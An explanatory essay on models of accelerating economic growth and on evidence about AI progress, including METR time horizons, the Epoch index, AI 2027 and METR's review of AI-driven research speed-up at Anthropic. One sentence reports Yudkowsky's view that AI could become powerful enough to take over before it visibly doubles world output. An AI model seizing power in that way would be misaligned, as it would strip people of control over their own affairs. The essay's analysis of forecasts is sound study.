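The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent, and the calculated uncertainty in the end date was 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the formula gives a believable 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

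For some decades, the population was larger than the formula predicted. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of population growth to 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year. The formula gives 1.7 per cent for that year. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still above the prediction in 1994. By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century, while the formula required it to keep rising. In 2020 the population grew by about 1 per cent, and the formula required about 15. For early October 2026 the formula gives 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the actual number.

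Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. He draws on the economist Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. A formula that had matched nearly 2,000 years of estimates failed within a few decades because it didn't account for parents choosing to have fewer children.

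### Why more people could mean faster progress

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a clearer cause in 1993. In the simplest version of his argument, technology determines how many people the world can feed at a fixed, low income, so population P rises in proportion to technology A. Each person has some chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people, and since population grows in step with technology,

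dP/dt = cP²

where c is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.

Before industrialisation, a better plough could feed more people, some of whom would think of further improvements. Fully automated AI research would form the same loop, with better software making it possible to run more AI researchers, who would then improve the software further.

Kremer tested the argument on population estimates covering a million years. Roodman reports that one version of the test gave a p of about 2.0, and another, using data up to 1960, gave 2.2. Kremer also compared regions that had been cut off from one another since the end of the last ice age, and found that those that started with more people later had more advanced technology. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to ancient population figures. But there were only a handful of such regions, and they differed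 in much besides population.

Falling fertility broke the loop, since richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. AI might restore it, because a company with more money can run more AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes a similar point, that limits due to human biology might change if machines could substitute for human labour. It leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

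### A hyperbola with random shocks

Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push growth off any smooth curve, and their effects last. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. Roodman built such shocks into a model of gross world product, the world's total output. In rough form,

g = sY^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is output, s is a constant for the strength of reinvestment, and δ covers gains and losses from outside the loop, such as depreciation. B is p − 1, so any B above zero produces acceleration.

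His preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019, with output of $73.6 trillion. From these he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes p 1.55 and means each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last. In half of the model's simulations from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

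That last figure assumes the model is right, and Roodman found signs that it isn't. When he fitted it only to data before 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. On a smooth hyperbola with his exponent and end date, the doubling that ended in 2019 would have taken 13 years instead of 19.

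The date when the model's output becomes infinite also depends on the data. Adding estimates back to a million years ago moves it to 2041, or to 2060 if the model uses yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade. Using population data alone gives 2175. Roodman does not expect infinite output on any date. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off.

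### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the same history as a few eras of exponential growth. In this account, a new way of making a living starts small and grows at its own constant rate until it dominates the economy, whose growth then settles at that rate. Hanson tried one version that adds the eras' outputs together and another that lets an old and a new era complement or substitute for each other. The table gives the results from the May 2000 draft.

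| Era | Doubling time when outputs add | Start of dominance | Doubling time when eras interact | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson found the unnamed era hard to interpret, since it seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum of exponentials to fit. He preferred the interacting version, in which farming largely replaced hunting, so the change to farming was sharp, while industry and farming complemented each other, so the change to industry was slow. When he wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years and had not yet reached the industrial era's full rate of doubling every 6.3 years.

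Hanson suggests that faster growth did not begin earlier because each growth mode requires an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it.

Both versions fit the data better than a hyperbola did, with an average error of under 2 per cent compared with 10 per cent. But we would expect them to fit more closely, because they have eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three.

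The two accounts of history are closer than they look. In the interacting version, output grew about 480-fold during the hunting era, and the growth rate in the next era was about 240 times as high. Output grew about 190-fold during the farming era, and the growth rate then rose about 150-fold. From one era to the next, the growth rate rose almost in proportion to output. This corresponds to a p of about 1.9, close to von Foerster and Kremer's estimates of about 2. The accounts differ mainly within each era, where Hanson's growth rate is constant and the hyperbola's rises.

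Hanson forecast the next era's growth rate by assuming that it would exceed the present era's by about as much as in earlier transitions. Farming's doubling time was 246 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was 144 times shorter than farming's. He added a third ratio, of about 150, by comparing hunting's doubling time with that of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing the present doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next era.

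The three figures are less precise than their closeness suggests, because they come from only three transitions, one of them in a different quantity. The version that adds outputs gives figures from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less precise, ranging in the draft from 1963, which had already passed, to 2162. According to the abstract of the December 2000 version, the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

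Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted in 1900. The version that adds outputs gave a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The interacting version, which he preferred and used for the two-week forecast, gave only a 22-fold rise.

Successive exponentials could add up to singular growth. Suppose the next era lasted nine doublings of two weeks each, and every later era also lasted nine doublings but grew 150 times as fast as the one before. The first would take 18 weeks, the second about 20 hours, and all the rest together less than ten minutes. Roodman made the same observation about a cascade of such revolutions. Hanson left open how many more eras were possible, but thought it very likely that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

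### Whether ancient data can decide

The main criticism of the hyperbola is that nobody knows how fast the ancient economy grew. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined population estimates based on archaeological remains and found almost no sign that the industrial revolution continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a single jump in the growth rate fits at least as well. He does not claim to have established Hanson's eras either, and thinks growth before modern times may have been too irregular to fit any simple curve.

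A small error in one population estimate can make a slowdown look like an acceleration. The commonly used estimates of world population are about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth clearly accelerated. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, one and a half times the usual estimate, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed.

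Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be this unreliable. He argued that discarding them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without adding any for sudden jumps. People believe in separate agricultural and industrial revolutions partly because of the same guesswork about the distant past. The data after 1500 are much better, and he thinks three exponentials fit them terribly because the growth rate kept rising for several centuries.

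Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output, which means p = 2, although any p above 1 would be enough for a singularity. But Roodman agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and praised the evidence in Garfinkel's paper that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions.

Roodman had also tested how errors in the ancient data would affect his model. Changing the oldest figures by a factor of about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved the end date only to 2043 or 2050. This answers the concern that estimates of ancient output are systematically too high or too low, but not Garfinkel's objection. The test shifts all the figures in the same direction, whereas one wrong figure between two correct ones can create or hide an acceleration.

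Garfinkel's criticism therefore holds for the period before 1500 and Christiano's reply for the period after. The reliable record contains one long acceleration followed by several decades without acceleration, which is too little to distinguish a hyperbola with large shocks from a gradual change between two exponentials.

### Three forecasts for AI

Hanson treats AI as the possible start of another era. His draft mentions predictions that computers would replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the raw computing power of a brain, around the mid-2020s. Growth would jump to a much higher rate and stay there until it reached a limit or another era began. The abruptness of the jump would depend on whether AI replaced the existing economy, as farming replaced hunting, or relied on it, as industry did.

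Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, meaning one that people could see coming in economic statistics. According to AI Impacts, his test is whether world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Growth would average about 19 per cent a year during the four-year doubling and 100 per cent during the one-year doubling, so even a gradual takeoff would be unlike anything in the historical record.

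Every hyperbola with a p of up to 3 passes this test. With Roodman's p of 1.55, the four-year doubling would end more than five years before the one-year doubling began. With a p of 2, the gap would be two years. A sudden new era could fail the test. If a new sector doubled every two weeks and added its output to an economy that doubles every 15 years, world output would complete its first four-year doubling only about a week before completing its first one-year doubling. Total output figures would give almost no warning.

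In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Christiano described how smooth growth could produce jumps. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about 5 percentage points to total growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output, and about 10 points a year or two later. He thought this could make a transition too fast for his test, but that this was unlikely because the automated part would still depend so much on the rest of the economy.

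Yudkowsky expects a sharper break. He doubts that AI would produce a four-year doubling of world output before it became powerful enough to take over, partly because of regulation and slow adoption. He also argues that growth rates set by human inventors may not continue once humans no longer do the inventing. This weakens Hanson's forecast and the hyperbolic one equally, since both extrapolate from the human record. But the argument gives no alternative growth rate, so economic history can't support or undermine it until the break has happened or failed to happen.

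The philosopher David Thorstad objects to all forecasts of sustained acceleration. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that it is an extraordinary claim that growth will keep accelerating until AI is far more intelligent than people, and that supporters have not supplied the evidence this claim needs. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess ratings.

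The chess example is weak because the Elo scale is logarithmic. The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the question either, because growth can still accelerate if the research workforce expands fast enough to compensate, as it may have done for much of history. Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim that acceleration would be sustained. World population growth accelerated for centuries, with a plausible mechanism and a close statistical fit, then stopped accelerating in 1968 while there was still ample room for more people.

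## What the records of AI progress show

The record of AI progress is much shorter than that of the world economy, but it contains almost as many doublings. According to METR, the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can handle doubled about 13 times between 2019 and January 2026, compared with 15 or 16 times for world output since 10,000 BC.

### Task length as a measure of progress

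METR calls its measure the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable human times for a task, it estimates one. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

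P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to the one in Jones's model. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a specialist who already knows the code may need much less time. A computer can check the answer to every task, which is often impossible in research.

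*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the measurement in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling times, with 95 per cent intervals where METR reports them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
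|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes because METR kept its old results for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, although most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. The size of the measured acceleration therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included.

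### One change of slope or continuous acceleration

The estimated doubling time falls from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting date moves later. This could mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking, but a single change of slope would give the same pattern, because a later starting date leaves out more of the slow years.

Two invented paths both start with a horizon of two seconds in January 2019. On the first, the horizon doubles every eight months until January 2024 and every four months from then on. On the second, the first doubling takes 9.4 months and each later one takes 7 per cent less time than the one before.

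| January of | One change of slope | Continuous acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 2023 | 2.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 2024 | 6.0 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2025 | 48 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 2026 | 6.4 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 2027 | 51 hours | 89 hours |
| 2028 | 410 hours | 3,200 hours |

The second path reaches infinity in March 2030 and the first never does, but up to January 2026 they never differ by more than a factor of 1.6. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Average doubling times calculated from 2019, 2023 and 2024 would be 6.2, 4.8 and 4.0 months on the first path, and 6.2, 4.8 and 4.5 months on the second.

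The best way to tell a faster steady exponential from superexponential growth would be to measure the doubling time using only models released after the suspected change. It would stay at four months on the steady path, but on the superexponential path it would fall from about 3.5 months at the start of 2026 to 1.8 months two years later. A known cause at the time of the suspected change would also favour a single change. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees two trends in METR's data, with a doubling time of around 3.5 months after the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

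METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola, and the exponential fitted much better. But the comparison only included models released by March 2025, so it left out most of the models on the faster trend. Later results have not settled the matter. Using METR's results file with models up to April 2026, Poleg estimates doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The second figure is almost the same as in January, but three more months would have shortened it by less than 3 per cent on either invented path.

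### Near the top of METR's scale

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction cut the estimated 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of older models less, so the trend now bends upwards slightly less.

Several other reasonable choices in the analysis would also lower the latest horizons. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, at 12 hours. Leaving out public tasks reduces this to about 7 hours. Using other curves to model the chance of success lowers recent horizons by up to 35 per cent. Allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower them by about 30 per cent, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

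These changes affect the level more than the trend. If the latest horizon were 40 per cent lower, that would remove about three-quarters of a doubling. The two years to January 2026 had about eight doublings of 89 days each, so the average doubling time would rise only to about 97 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated the human times as uncertain and reached a similar conclusion. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, it underestimated how long those tasks take an average expert, and the true trend is steeper.

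A bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Both invented paths pass 16 hours within a month of each other in mid-2026, so the measurements become unreliable before the paths have separated. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

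### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it combines results from many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the slope since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

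A straight line on this index means exponential growth, because each point stands for a proportional improvement. In the earlier threshold calculation, 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in training compute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converts points into task lengths, with about five points for each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. That horizon therefore doubles every 7.5 months at 8 points a year and every four months at 15 points a year. The conversion is based on models that METR also tested, so the agreement with METR's trend is not independent confirmation.

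The record looks more like two straight lines that meet in 2024 than one curve that keeps getting steeper. The rise from 14 to 16 points a year could be the start of another acceleration, but the two periods overlap and the higher figure depends on only two models.

### How the choice of scale changes the shape

The Elo scale for chess is also logarithmic. If a program gains 40 points a year, its rating rises linearly, while its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially, by about 26 per cent a year. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord argues that there is often no agreement on which scale is natural.

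A change of scale can also turn steady progress into a singularity. Ord's example is reliability, which engineers can measure as either the percentage of correct results or the average time between failures. If a system's error rate falls by one percentage point a year, the average time between failures grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

| Year | Steps performed correctly | Average number of steps between failures |
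|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The middle and last columns describe the same system, but the middle column follows a straight line and the last follows a hyperbola with p equal to 2. In year 4, the system stops making mistakes on this kind of work, which is physically possible.

Ord considers METR's time horizon to be somewhat like the average time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean an AI system could do tasks like METR's of any length with perfect reliability. The system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily shorten a round of AI improvement, so a superexponential rise in horizons would be weak evidence that the research loop was speeding up.

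The choice of scale affects a quantity's growth rate more than it affects whether the quantity reaches infinity by a finite date. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Switching between Elo points and odds therefore can't create or remove such a date, but switching to a percentage can remove one, because a percentage stops at 100.

### The curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of superexponential horizons comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the forecast's superexponential version, each doubling of the horizon takes about 10 per cent less time than the last. The reasoning is that each doubling requires fewer new skills than the one before. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two may require learning to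 plan.

This assumption largely determines the result. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, all the remaining doublings together take ten times as long as the next one. If the next one takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months, whether AI can now do 15-second tasks or 15-hour tasks. The forecast is very sensitive to the assumed 10 per cent, which the data could not establish. In the invented example above, even a 7 per cent reduction per doubling was almost impossible to distinguish from a single change of slope.

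The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later replaced this with a more detailed model. The new model relates the horizon to effective compute, allows each doubling to need less effective compute than the last, and includes the effect of AI on the speed of research. Doubling times can shrink without feedback, if long tasks turn out to be similar to one another, or through feedback, if AI research speeds up. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

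The early results were below the scenario's curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter replied that the superexponential line reached four hours by the end of that year, roughly eight times GPT-5's horizon. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, was 75 per cent, while the scenario required 85.

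The four-hour forecast came closer than expected. According to Naam, METR's chart shows an 80 per cent horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast. But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and this model is at the edge of what METR can measure. By late 2026 the forecast curve was well ahead of the actual models again. Naam reads the curve as predicting tasks that take people months, while Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models were at 30 to 40 hours.

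The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up research has done better. In November 2026, thezvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speedup at Anthropic was several months ahead of that forecast.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Extending a trend in horizons also assumes that its inputs keep growing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on computing power also leads to better algorithms, and the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grew half as fast, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

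Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its computing power. In one case, AI would reach 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

The model assumes there is no self-sustaining software explosion, so it can't be evidence against one. It also doesn't easily explain the change of slope in 2024. If horizons started growing about twice as fast without a similar increase in the growth of computing power, something else must affect them, and the seven-year delay could be too long. The model is still a reason for caution about long extrapolations, because the faster trend has lasted only two years and computing power grew rapidly throughout.

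### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A growth rate can rise without any feedback from AI. For example, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If both companies kept to their trends, the growth rate of the total would level off near 10-fold a year.

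Companies' own figures on automation provide more direct evidence about feedback. Anthropic's automation index rose to 26 per cent in August 2026, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Neither share can exceed 100 per cent, so both must eventually level off even if research keeps accelerating. They also don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

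Anthropic has a separate threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

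METR's main estimate is that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

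These figures put AI's contribution a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The uncertainty range includes values on both sides of 2.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

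Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months before. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the staff's figure were accurate, it would imply a speed-up of only about 2.3 times, assuming as before that labour contributes a third of research effort, which is not far from METR's estimate.

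METR also acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist builds a rival explanation on this possibility in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their earlier rate until late 2025, when they sped up similarly. If the same training method caused both accelerations, Anthropic's was a later instance of OpenAI's. The industry as a whole has sped up about twofold, not fourfold, since early 2024.

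According to 80,000 Hours, METR replied that a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's steeper slope has lasted too, and it began before AI agents were much help with research, so METR's reply is not decisive. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but other spending, such as on experiments, could still have contributed.

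The evidence for a recent acceleration also depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models make that harder to believe, but only Anthropic and METR have seen their full results.

An acceleration may not continue even if AI caused it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A twofold speed-up, mostly from extra AI labour, is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large gain. It doesn't show whether the shortage would matter at five or ten times the speed, or whether progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The slope of Anthropic's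 scores should rise again in 2027 if AI's contribution keeps growing, but stay the same if the earlier rise came from a new training method.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Test scores may also rise faster than AI's usefulness in real research. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on its own researchers' tasks, grouped by task length. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours still needed human help. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam read the monthly success rates as roughly flat.

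OpenAI extended the series in November, and Google DeepMind published similar figures for a single period. Naam estimates that AI could do research tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80 per cent reliability. The 16-minute estimate is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons calculated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

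A constant gap between tests and real research tasks would be consistent with exponential progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, performance on real research tasks would be about 20 months behind the tests. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, performance on real research will fall further behind the tests, and forecasts based on test scores will predict that AI can take over the work sooner than it actually can.

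However, researchers choose which tasks to give to AI, and they probably choose harder ones as it improves. If they used to delegate routine two-hour tasks and now delegate difficult ones, the success rate on two-hour tasks could stay flat even as AI got much better. Researchers might also combine tasks that AI can do into larger projects, which would remove the smaller tasks from the record. OpenAI could test for this by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks and having people judge the results.
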